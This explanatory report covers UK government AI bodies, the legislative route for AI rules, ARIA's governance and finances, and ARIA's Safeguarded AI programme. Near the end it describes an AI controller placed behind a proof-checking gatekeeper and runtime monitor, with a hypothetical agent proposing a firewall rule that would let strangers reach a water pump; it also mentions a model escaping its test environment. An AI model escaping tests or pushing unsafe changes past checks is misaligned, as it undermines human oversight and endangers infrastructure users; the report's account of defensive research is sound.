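# Government AI research and advisory bodies in the UK: ARIA, the AI taskforces and their influence on policy

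## Who advises the British government on AI, and how a proposal becomes law

In the United Kingdom, ministers set government policy on artificial intelligence (AI), Parliament makes the law, and a changing group of public bodies and individual experts advises both. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research, some of it on AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a team inside government, tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers have also set up temporary taskforces, commissioned outsiders to write single reports and appointed personal advisers. None of these bodies or advisers can give companies orders, and their advice binds AI developers only if ministers or Parliament turn it into a rule. Much of it instead leads to government spending, speeches or agreements that companies can leave.

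### Five kinds of body

The bodies differ in how much law stands behind them, and so in how easily a new Prime Minister can remove them.

| Kind of body | Who creates it | Who can abolish it | Whom it answers to | Legal powers | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | The Prime Minister | The Prime Minister | A Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament | Yes; its ministers hold them under many Acts | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 2023 to 2026 |
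| Arm's-length body | Ministers, or Parliament by an Act | Ministers; if it has its own Act, Parliament, or ministers using a power in that Act | Usually its own board, then ministers | Varies; some are regulators | ARIA |
| Taskforce | The Prime Minister or another minister | The same | The Prime Minister or another minister | None | Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, July 2026 |
| Commissioned review | A minister, who sets its terms of reference | The same; otherwise it ends with its report | The minister who asked for it | None | AI Opportunities Action Plan, commissioned July 2024 |
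| Personal adviser | The Prime Minister or another minister | The same | Whoever made the appointment | None | Prime Ministerial adviser on AI, a post announced in July 2026 |

A department is easy to close, though it looks the most permanent of the five. The Prime Minister needs no prior approval from Parliament, according to *Machinery of government changes*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The Prime Minister must usually lay a "transfer of functions order" before Parliament afterwards, but it generally stands unless MPs object. Acts tend to give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so the powers can move easily between departments. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 to show his commitment to innovation and growth. Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, the month he took office, and divided its work among other departments.

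Ministers fund an arm's-length body and appoint its leaders but do not run it from day to day. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* describes the three types that the Cabinet Office recognises. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, remains legally part of its department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Health and Safety Executive, is outside the department and works within a framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, has civil servants but no minister of its own. *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* requires officials to get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before anyone announces a new body.

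ARIA is protected by its own Act, passed in 2022, so a minister cannot close it by decision alone. AISI is a unit of the civil service with no Act of its own, so when Burnham reorganised the government he could move it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office without a parliamentary vote on AISI. He announced the move in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, alongside a dozen other changes.

Taskforces, reviews and advisers exist only because a minister wants them, and their influence comes from access. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser who chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, reports directly to Burnham, while the taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary (the most senior civil servant) and the AI minister, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Reviewers have narrower access. Under the terms of reference for the *AI Opportunities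 Action Plan* (2024), the work was to produce a recommended plan for the Secretary of State. Personal appointments can be very short. The Treasury's two AI Champions for financial services were appointed to the voluntary role from 20 January to 30 September 2026, and under the *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* only the Chancellor could agree to an extension.

Select committees, made up of MPs, peers or both, belong to Parliament rather than the government. They question ministers and outside witnesses and publish recommendations, which ministers need not accept.

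### From advice to Act

Ministers have no legal duty to adopt a recommendation, so they can stop a proposal at the advice stage by doing nothing. Select committees at least get a published reply. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Ministers replied on 20 November. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, they did not commit to a bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and said only that they would keep the current framework under review.

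A minister who accepts a recommendation still needs the agreement of colleagues. The relevant Cabinet policy committee must agree to what goes into a bill, and the Treasury can block anything that costs money. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November 2026, with himself as chair. The Prime Minister will therefore probably be the colleague best placed to stop a proposal on AI.

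The next stage is consultation, though ministers can often skip it. They may publish a white paper, which states the policy they intend to follow, and invite comments, or they may publish a draft bill for a parliamentary committee to examine. Opponents cannot veto a proposal at this stage, but they can persuade ministers to back down, and a court can occasionally intervene if ministers promised to consult and then did so unfairly.

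To become a government bill, the proposal then needs a place in the legislative programme, the list of bills that ministers plan to put to Parliament in a session of about a year. The department bids for a place, and the Cabinet's Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee considers how politically urgent the bill is, how far the drafting has got, and whether regulations under an older Act, or no legislation at all, would be enough. The government's guide *Legislative process* describes this procedure, and bill teams still begin with a bid under the civil service manual *Guide to making legislation* (2013, updated September 2025). The Cabinet settles the final list, and the King reads it out at the opening of the session. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted, although Labour had promised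 binding rules on AI developers in its 2024 manifesto.

Any MP or peer can introduce a bill without a slot in the government's legislative programme, but these bills rarely become law because the government controls most of the time in the Commons. A private member's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have created an AI Authority, was introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025. It never went beyond first reading, according to *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's overview of UK AI regulation.

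First reading is a formality in which a clerk reads out the bill's title. At second reading the House debates the bill's principle and votes. A defeat ends the bill, though governments seldom lose. In committee, members go through the text line by line, and at report stage the whole House can change it again. Third reading is a final debate, at which the Commons cannot amend the bill but the Lords can still make minor clarifying changes. The other House then repeats the sequence.

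Amendments matter a good deal for AI because they can add rules that were not in the original bill. They must be close enough to the bill's subject, and the government's own amendments need clearance from the same Cabinet committee that allots the slots. In October 2026 ministers tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential services. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish refusal. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, probably leaving Parliament a single day to examine it. The complaint about time is fair whatever one thinks of the clause. A proposal added this way skips the white paper, the King's Speech and the second-reading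 debate, which would normally give opponents warning of it.

Both Houses have to agree on the same text, and a bill can go back and forth between them several times. If they cannot agree before the session ends, the bill usually falls. The Lords can usually only delay a bill, because the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons pass most bills without their consent after about a year. The King then gives Royal Assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708, and the bill becomes an Act.

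Even then, little may change at once. Some provisions start automatically, commonly two months later, but others start only when ministers choose a date, which they can put off for years. Many Acts set only an outline and let ministers fill in the detail through regulations. Parliament can reject regulations but almost never amend them. Under the "affirmative" procedure both Houses must vote in favour, while under the "negative" procedure the regulations stand unless one House votes them down. Courts can strike out regulations that go beyond what the Act allows. On a fast-moving subject like AI, much of the substance is in the regulations, since a clause that lets ministers "make provision" about AI developers imposes no duty on any developer until the regulations exist.

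### Acting without a new Act

Spending is the quickest alternative to legislation. Parliament approves departmental spending every year in large blocks, so ministers can start a programme without a specific bill if the Treasury agrees. According to 10 Downing Street, the 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous Spending Review. This spending buys knowledge and equipment for the state, but it places no duty on AI companies and the next Chancellor can end it.

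Ministers can also seek voluntary agreements with companies. DSIT announced one with Anthropic, an American AI developer, in February 2025, on the day it gave AISI its present name. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described it as a deal on AI opportunities that would help the economy grow. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Both accounts can be true, because under a voluntary arrangement each company decides model by model whether to give AISI access. The Business, Innovation,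 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Guidance to existing regulators is slower but reaches further into ordinary business. Ministers publish principles and ask bodies such as the competition or financial regulators to apply them. Guidance without an Act behind it cannot expand a regulator's powers, so its force depends on existing law. That law can still be effective. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain in late 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority needed no new legislation to state that consumer protection law applied in full. It also said that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to British consumers.

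### Why Britain has relied on existing regulators

Successive governments have preferred this last route as the general rule for AI. Rishi Sunak's government set it out in the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper listed five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields without a new legal duty to do so. Ministers argued that a single AI regulator would duplicate and confuse the work of bodies that already knew their sectors, and that early legislation might deter investment.

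Labour ministers kept the main argument, that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the state should regulate the vast majority of systems at the point of use. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this argument in a written answer of 23 February 2026, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, a website that copies the parliamentary record (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On this view, the same language model raises different problems in a bank than in a hospital, and the financial and medical regulators can judge them better than an AI office could. In an answer two months earlier, Narayan said that data protection, competition, equality and sector law already covered AI, and promised action where they fell short (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

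Smith also argues that Britain has no developer of general-purpose frontier models and depends on American and Chinese firms that may withhold products. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI statute at the time, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how such a law would affect access.

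Point-of-use regulation suits harms that a user or a deploying firm causes. It does not suit a model that escapes its test environment or helps to build a more powerful successor inside the developer's offices, because there is not yet a bank or hospital for a regulator to supervise. For this reason the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants safeguards that apply during training and internal testing. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause training and testing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers' reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights again relied on existing regulators, but these cannot fill the gap unless Parliament extends their remit.

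### The bodies by date, 2017 to December 2026

- **October 2017:** Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, delivered an independent review of the British AI industry to ministers.
- **2018:** The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on data and AI.
- **2019:** The AI Council, a committee of outside experts, began work. It lasted until 2023.
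- **April 2020:** The government launched the Vaccine Taskforce, which later AI taskforces took as their model.
- **February 2022:** The Act that created ARIA received Royal Assent. The agency began work in January 2023.
- **February 2023:** Sunak created DSIT.
- **April 2023:** Sunak announced a taskforce on foundation models, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.
- **November 2023:** The AI Safety Institute replaced the taskforce.
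- **July 2024:** DSIT published terms of reference for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan appeared in January 2025.
- **February 2025:** The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
- **July 2026:** Burnham abolished DSIT, created the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce there. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
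- **30 November 2026:** AISI published a letter to the Prime Minister that warned of AI capabilities outpacing human oversight. Burnham announced the Cabinet committee on AI the same day.
- **2 December 2026:** The government still had no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026); Burnham wanted common international principles first.

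## An arm's-length research agency: how ARIA was set up

Unlike the other bodies that advise on AI, ARIA has its own Act of Parliament. It is not mainly an AI body, and also funds research on brain disorders, robot hardware, crops and climate measurement.

Boris Johnson's government proposed ARIA. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, had long argued for a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Ministers confirmed their plans in the Queen's Speech of October 2019 and set out a budget of £800 million in July 2020. According to a House of Lords briefing on the bill, MPs generally welcomed the agency but questioned its mandate, composition and accountability, particularly its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The bill entered the Commons on 2 March 2021 and received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022. ARIA came into legal existence on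 25 January 2023.

### What ARIA may do, and what ministers may tell it to do

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* has only 14 sections. Section 2 lets ARIA conduct scientific research, including in the social sciences, and develop, exploit, collect, share and publish scientific knowledge. ARIA can do this work itself or fund others to do it, in the UK or abroad, through grants, loans, prizes or shares in companies. In all of this it must "have regard to" the benefit to the United Kingdom, through economic growth, innovation or quality of life. This duty is fairly weak, because ARIA must consider the national benefit but need not show that any particular grant produced one.

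Section 3 of the Act that set up ARIA allows the agency to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that ARIA will probably realise only a small fraction of its goals, but that a failed project could still solve part of a problem or bring together people who would not otherwise have met.

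According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former adviser to two governments on AI, told MPs in September 2025 that having the agency's risk appetite in statute, under section 3, helps it deal with outsiders, including the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. Section 3 uses the word "may", so a cautious future board could back safe projects without breaking the law, although Clifford has since written that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk.

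Section 5 contains the only power to give ARIA orders. The Secretary of State can direct it where this is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. The explanatory notes give the example of a minister stopping a particular partnership. A minister cannot use this power merely because they think a programme is wasteful or want ARIA to study a different question about AI.

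Ministers have indirect influence over ARIA. Most importantly, they decide how much money it gets. They can also attach conditions to its grant under section 4 and demand information under section 6, and ARIA needs their consent to what it pays its staff.

The clearest test of ARIA's independence so far was its climate cooling programme, which funds research into ways of reducing global temperatures and drew strong public objections. Clifford thanked the Secretary of State for an "extremely robust defence" of ARIA's independence during the dispute, and none of the projects closed. The Act gave ministers no obvious ground for stopping the programme, but a less sympathetic minister could have put pressure on ARIA at the next budget.

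### The board and the ten-year protection

Under Schedule 1, the Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive members, who must form a majority of the board. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat automatically. The chair appoints the executive members, including the chief executive, after consulting the non-executives. The Secretary of State must consent to these appointments, but can refuse only on national security grounds. The Secretary of State appointed the first chief executive directly. No chief executive can serve more than two terms of up to five years each.

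The rules on dismissal are less protective. A minister can remove an executive member only for reasons of national security, but can remove the chair or any other non-executive, apart from the Chief Scientific Adviser, on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate". So a minister who could not choose ARIA's chief executive could still replace the chair, who makes that appointment. This looks like the weakest point in ARIA's legal independence, although no minister appears to have tried to do this.

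Section 8 prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA by regulations until 24 February 2032, ten years after the Act was passed. After that, they must consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Parliament could still repeal the whole Act at any time. Section 8 does not guarantee funding either. Section 4 allows the Secretary of State to make grants but does not require it, so a government that wanted to be rid of ARIA before 2032 could leave it in existence with almost nothing to spend.

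### No duty to advise the government

The Act does not require ARIA to advise ministers on AI or anything else. Section 2 mentions advice, but as one of the ways ARIA can support other people's research. Section 6 requires ARIA to give the Secretary of State information for their functions in relation to ARIA, such as grants and appointments. A minister could use this duty to ask how a programme is going, but hardly to commission a paper on how to regulate AI companies.

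ARIA is still free to share what it learns, but at first it was reluctant. Ilan Gur, its founding chief executive, told the committee he had wanted ARIA to create technical options and leave the choices to policymakers, because nobody at the agency holds elected office. He came to think he had kept it "a little bit too distant" from policy and regulation. Staff on the neurotechnology programme, who had barely dealt with regulators at the start, found that they knew things about the field that regulators needed to know.

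The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked how such knowledge would reach the rest of government, and whether ARIA would write to the business secretary to say that a promising technology belonged in the industrial strategy. Clifford replied that ARIA tended to reach other departments through its sponsor, then DSIT. This arrangement made sense until July 2026, when one department stopped handling both ARIA and AI policy.

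### How the money reaches a project

ARIA hires programme directors, usually scientists or entrepreneurs, for three to five years and gives them considerable freedom. A director first chooses an "opportunity space", a broad area of research that ARIA considers important and neglected. The director then develops a thesis about what a few years of concentrated work in that area could achieve, and publishes it for comment. If the chief executive approves the resulting programme and its budget, the director invites proposals and selects a set of projects that fit together. ARIA also gives smaller seed awards to researchers with bold ideas in the same area. Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, began this way in an opportunity space on mathematics for safe AI.

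The directors' judgement matters more here than in most public funding. Outside reviewers comment on proposals, but Gur described directors overruling a reviewer who favoured the leading figure in a field, because a junior researcher's idea was closer to the thesis. ARIA's ethics committee cannot stop a project either. When Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, pressed him on this, Gur answered that committee decisions would drift towards whatever everyone could accept. For climate cooling, ARIA appointed a separate panel of international experts. They also cannot halt the work, but they can see its documents and voice concerns publicly without permission.

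Directors review their projects every quarter and rate them red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on cheaper computing hardware for AI, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Directors can also expand or redirect work. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes a new £50 million laboratory that doubled the investment in Bramhavar's programme, and changes to parts of Safeguarded AI. It also mentions a planned programme on collective decision-making that ARIA has paused while its director is on extended leave, a drawback of building each programme around one person.

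Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked what would stop a director from leaving for an organisation to which they had just given £10 million. Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that the policy on what they did after leaving was still in development. He hoped to put it to the board within about four weeks.

ARIA's structure keeps changing. The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026) quotes ARIA's current chief executive on merging 14 opportunity spaces into seven in August 2026. A third group of programme directors will start in May 2027.

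### Budget, spending and staff

The government originally committed £800 million to ARIA. In the 2025 Spending Review, it promised at least £1 billion, which Onwurah described as £1 billion over five years. ARIA draws cash from its sponsoring department as it needs it, up to a yearly limit, rather than holding the money in a bank account.

Unlike many public bodies, ARIA faces few questions when it asks for its money. Malthouse, a former minister, said that in his experience officials often use a public body's requests for money to supervise it in detail. Clifford and Gur told him that this did not happen to ARIA. The Treasury and the department approved a single business case for the whole agency, so finance teams handle each later request and individual programmes need no fresh approval. Clifford and Gur also said that nobody had asked ARIA to find savings when the Treasury was looking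 for them across government. The arrangement rests on agreements with the department and the Treasury, and a future Chancellor could tighten it without amending the Act.

By March 2026 ARIA had 15 programmes and 86 staff, up from 53 staff a year earlier. Its spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, of which £128.5 million went on research, £10.4 million on staff and £13.3 million on other running costs. Its spending limit for 2025–26 was £183.9 million, so it left more than £31 million unspent. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because directors need to be able to stop work that is going badly.

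MPs had worried about slow spending before. In September 2025 Onwurah quoted a press report that ARIA had spent just £16.5 million on research in two years. (The accounts give that figure for 2024–25 alone.) Gur replied that ARIA had already committed roughly £400 million, to be paid out over programmes lasting three to five years. The next accounts support his reply, since research spending rose almost eightfold and active funding agreements reached £514.1 million. This shows that ARIA can distribute its funding, but it is too early to say much about results, and the directors expect many projects to fail.

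A more persistent complaint concerns where the money goes. One MP said in 2025 that over half of it went to London and the south-east, and Gardner, who represents a West Midlands seat, noted that her region got 0.8%. In the awards made during 2025–26, London and the south-east received 40%, but a further 27.6% went to the East of England, which includes Cambridge. The West Midlands received 1.0%. Nearly 15% went abroad, as the Act permits.

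### Compared with UKRI and DARPA

| | ARIA | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began work | 2023 | 2018 | 1958 |
| Purpose | Breakthroughs in any science or technology | Research in all disciplines, and business innovation | Technology for American national security |
| Who chooses most projects | A programme director, with the chief executive's approval | Panels that weigh expert reviews | A programme manager |
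| Approximate budget | £1 billion over five years | More than £8 billion a year | $4 billion a year |
| Freedom of information law | Exempt | Applies | Applies |

UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, operates under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. The Act lets ministers direct how UKRI allocates its grant, although they must have regard to the principle that expert evaluation is the best way to judge individual proposals. Ministers have no such general power over ARIA, and its directors do not have to follow reviewers' recommendations. Clifford argued that ARIA can be opinionated because it is such a small part of public research funding. If it funded 90% of British research, a few directors would decide the future of whole disciplines on hunches.

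Emily Darlington, a Labour MP who had helped to set up the Technology Strategy Board, was less sure that ARIA would stay different. She said that the Technology Strategy Board's founders had also looked at DARPA and tried to build in an appetite for risk, but this faded as the organisation became Innovate UK, now part of UKRI. Clifford answered that Innovate UK has neither its own governing board nor a separate legal mandate to take risks. That is a real difference, but section 3 permits ARIA to take risks without requiring it to, so much will depend on who sits on its board.

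The main idea ARIA took from DARPA is the programme manager, a person with a limited term, a technical goal and the authority to move money between projects. The United States created DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet Sputnik launch, and its work contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS, according to CNA's *German and Dutch strategic innovation agencies to collaborate on AI chip design*. Germany, France and the Netherlands have founded comparable agencies since 2018.

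Gur thought ARIA's broad mission was an advantage over DARPA's model because it attracted people whose ideas fitted nowhere else, and that a new agency could plan for AI and start-ups from the beginning. But DARPA's narrower purpose has the advantage that the Pentagon can buy what its programmes produce, whereas ARIA has no such customer and must find companies, investors or public services to take its work further. DARPA also has well over ten times as much money each year.

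### A new chief executive and a new sponsor

Gur announced his departure in 2025, after about three years. He told MPs that ARIA's limited terms are meant to force the agency to re-examine its assumptions, and that the founding phase was over. The job drew 330 applicants. Kathleen Fisher took over on 2 February 2026 on a five-year contract. She is a computer scientist who specialises in cybersecurity and formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as intended. She had led the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, where in an earlier post she created a programme on military systems that are hard to hack. Clifford, who recruited her, has been reappointed as chair until August 2030.

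Fisher soon had to defend ARIA's partnerships with American investors. ARIA pays outside organisations, some of them American venture firms, to help researchers found companies. These partners must have operations in Britain, and ARIA's money does not go into their investment funds. Members of the House of Lords still pressed her on whether the resulting companies would stay in the country. Keeping them was "not only Aria's responsibility", she said, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The Act partly supports her position, since it requires ARIA only to have regard to the national benefit. But if the companies leave, the agency will be harder to justify to the taxpayers who fund it.

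ARIA has had three sponsoring departments in less than four years, and neither change required an amendment to the Act. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy took the bill through Parliament, and DSIT replaced it as sponsor in 2023. The latest accounts, which Fisher signed on 8 July 2026, still name DSIT. By September, after Burnham's reorganisation, ARIA's website named the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

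The change of sponsor matters more for policy than for ARIA's research. BIST now sponsors the agency, while the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is responsible for AI strategy. If ARIA still relies on its sponsor to reach the rest of government, its findings on AI must go through an additional department before they reach the Taskforce.

### The argument over freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover ARIA, because it applies to bodies on a list and Parliament never added ARIA. The Act lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds, and complain to the Information Commissioner if it refuses. Where older statutes use the same list to define a "public authority", Schedule 3 of the ARIA Act adds ARIA to the definition, so data protection law, for example, still covers it.

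The first argument for exempting ARIA from freedom of information law is that answering requests takes staff time away from research. Requests take up staff time at every public body, however, and the law already limits the burden. A body outside central government can refuse a request that would cost more than £450 to answer, equivalent to 18 hours of work, and it can refuse vexatious requests whatever they cost.

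Defenders therefore add that ARIA is unusually small and has to move fast. Successive governments have said that being subject to freedom of information law would hinder its agility. In September 2025, Onwurah objected to Clifford that DARPA, the US agency that ARIA imitates, is subject to such a law. A defender could reply that DARPA is far larger and can spare the staff. That reply was stronger when ARIA had a few dozen employees, but it now has 86 and more than £500 million in active agreements. Neither side gave the committee an estimate of how many requests ARIA would receive, so the size of the burden is unknown.

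Clifford relied mainly on a different claim, that the public loses little because ARIA publishes so much voluntarily. He called its approach "one of the most radically transparent" of any organisation of its type. There is good evidence for this. ARIA publishes programme theses before it funds them, and it put the proposals and contracts online after the objections to climate cooling. But ARIA chooses what to release, and a member of the public who wants something else, such as the internal advice against a project, has no right to it and nobody to appeal to.

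He also argued that an ARIA under freedom of information law but "way less transparent than it is today" would be worse than the present arrangement. Onwurah then moved on to another subject. Such an ARIA probably would be worse, but the comparison supports the exemption only if the law would make ARIA publish less, and he gave no reason to expect that. Many public bodies answer requests and also publish a great deal.

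The Comptroller and Auditor General audits ARIA's accounts, ministers lay its annual report before Parliament, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints against it. These checks show whether ARIA spent its money properly, but they rarely reveal why a director chose one project over another. A request to the sponsoring department might not reveal this either, because under the single business case officials do not examine each programme before releasing the money. On balance, the case for the exemption was reasonable for a new agency, but it weakens as ARIA grows. Ending the exemption would probably not need a new Act, since the Freedom of Information Act lets ministers add public bodies to its list by order.

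## Research as a contribution to policy: ARIA's AI programmes

ARIA pays for research and has no duty to advise ministers, so any influence it has on AI policy has to come mainly through that research. Research can supply a technique that a later rule requires, just as building regulations could require smoke alarms only once affordable ones existed. It can train people whom regulators and departments later hire, and produce evidence about whether a proposed rule would work. It can also show that something is feasible, which weakens an industry's claim that a rule is impossible to follow.

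The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the best case to examine because its founding director, the software engineer David Dalrymple ("davidad"), planned for it to influence policy. In 2024 ARIA presented it as a way to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), distinguished ARIA's role from that of AISI, whose technical work "very directly informs governance and policy". ARIA would instead do fundamental research that might open up new ways of governing AI in three to ten years.

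### A gatekeeper that checks proofs

Dalrymple began by criticising how people test AI. In a typical evaluation, testers put a fixed list of questions to a model and measure how often its answers are unsafe. This can reveal problems, but if testers find none, they still know little about the questions they did not ask, and users of a released model will ask many more. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, has the same weakness and takes a lot of labour. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation, including those nobody had tested.

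*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with other researchers, describes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. One use he had in mind was managing an electricity grid.

1. Experts on the grid, with AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the power stations, the lines, the demand and the uncertainty about each. People must audit this model, because every later step takes it as true.
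2. They write a safety specification that refers to the model. It might cap the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. Engineers adapt a frontier model into a controller for this one task, in a form that is easy to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world. The simplest version has the form P(B at time t₁ | A at time t₀) ≤ p: whenever condition A holds now, the probability of harm B at a later time is at most p. The system writes out the proof as a certificate.
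5. A simple program checks the certificate, and the "gatekeeper" lets the controller act only if the check succeeds. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, with poorer performance but stronger guarantees. A monitor also compares incoming data with the model, in case the real grid starts to behave in ways the model excluded.

The design relies on proofs being mechanical to check even when they are extremely hard to find. A short program that people have inspected can therefore check the work of an AI system that nobody trusts.

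Dalrymple expected sceptics to object that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete with an ordinary one, and that businesses would not adopt it even if it could. He set up a separate part of the programme to refute each objection, covering tools, machine learning and applications respectively. The applications had to be predictable in principle and well understood by scientists, with an existing method to compare against. Electricity grids and clinical trials might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can ask for anything, would not.

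So the gatekeeper could make the world safe from powerful AI only if governments and companies agreed to use such AI solely behind one. Dalrymple modelled this as a game in which each player's choice depends on how long the safe path takes and how much money it earns along the way. He estimated that players currently expect it to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profit available from unconstrained AI, which gives nobody a reason to cooperate. A successful programme, he estimated, would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. The game would then become a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too. The model is deliberately simplified and the numbers are his own estimates, but they show that he expected research to affect policy by convincing governments that the safe path was quick and profitable enough for them to accept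 the restriction.

### One firewall rule

A firewall is much simpler to verify than a power grid. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple later chose a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration, because power, water and air traffic systems that once used dedicated wires now communicate over the internet.

Suppose that a water company operates a pump remotely and wants only its control room to be able to reach it. The firewall in front of the pump examines each packet of data, which carries a source address, a destination address and a port number indicating the type of service. It has two rules:

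1. Pass the packet if its source is the control room and its destination is the pump.
2. Drop every other packet.

The specification requires every packet that the firewall passes to the pump to have the control room's source address. Testing cannot establish this. The older, still common form of internet addressing allows 2³² source addresses, and there are 2¹⁶ ports, so there are about 281 trillion combinations to test for this one pump. At a million packets a second, that would take almost nine years.

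A proof needs two cases. If a packet matches the first rule, its source is the control room, so the specification holds. If it does not match, the firewall drops it, and the specification still holds because it concerns only packets that get through. Every packet falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers all 281 trillion combinations.

Suppose an AI agent manages the firewall and proposes a new rule at the top of the list that would pass anything sent to port 443, so that staff can reach a company website. A stranger's packet to the pump on port 443 would then get through, which breaks the specification, so no valid proof exists. A good checker would return that packet as a counterexample. The gatekeeper would refuse the change and keep the old rules, whatever reasons the agent gave.

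The proof has limits, most of them in the specification. It shows that the packet carries the control room's address, but attackers can forge a source address, so it doesn't show that the control room sent the packet. It also offers no protection if someone has broken into the control room's computer. And a firewall that drops everything would satisfy the specification, so the company needs a second clause requiring legitimate packets to get through.

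A proof about a list of rules does not cover the program that applies them, the compiler that translated it or the chip that runs it, unless somebody verifies those too. The proof checker might also contain a bug. An engineer could type the wrong address for the control room, or connect the pump to a second cable that bypasses the firewall.

A grid is also harder to model accurately than a packet. A packet is a string of bits, so a model of it can be almost exact, whereas a model of weather and electricity demand is always an approximation. A certificate of "at most one failure in a million" is only as reliable as that approximation.

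### Why ARIA changed course

The machine-learning part of the programme was to be a single £18 million award to a non-profit in Britain. ARIA first paid up to five teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months. In the interview, dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable at release than he had expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop at once, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed.

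ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because the market was about to supply the same thing. This was a good use of the freedom ARIA gives its directors, though hard on teams that had spent months on proposals. Few public funders would have done the same.

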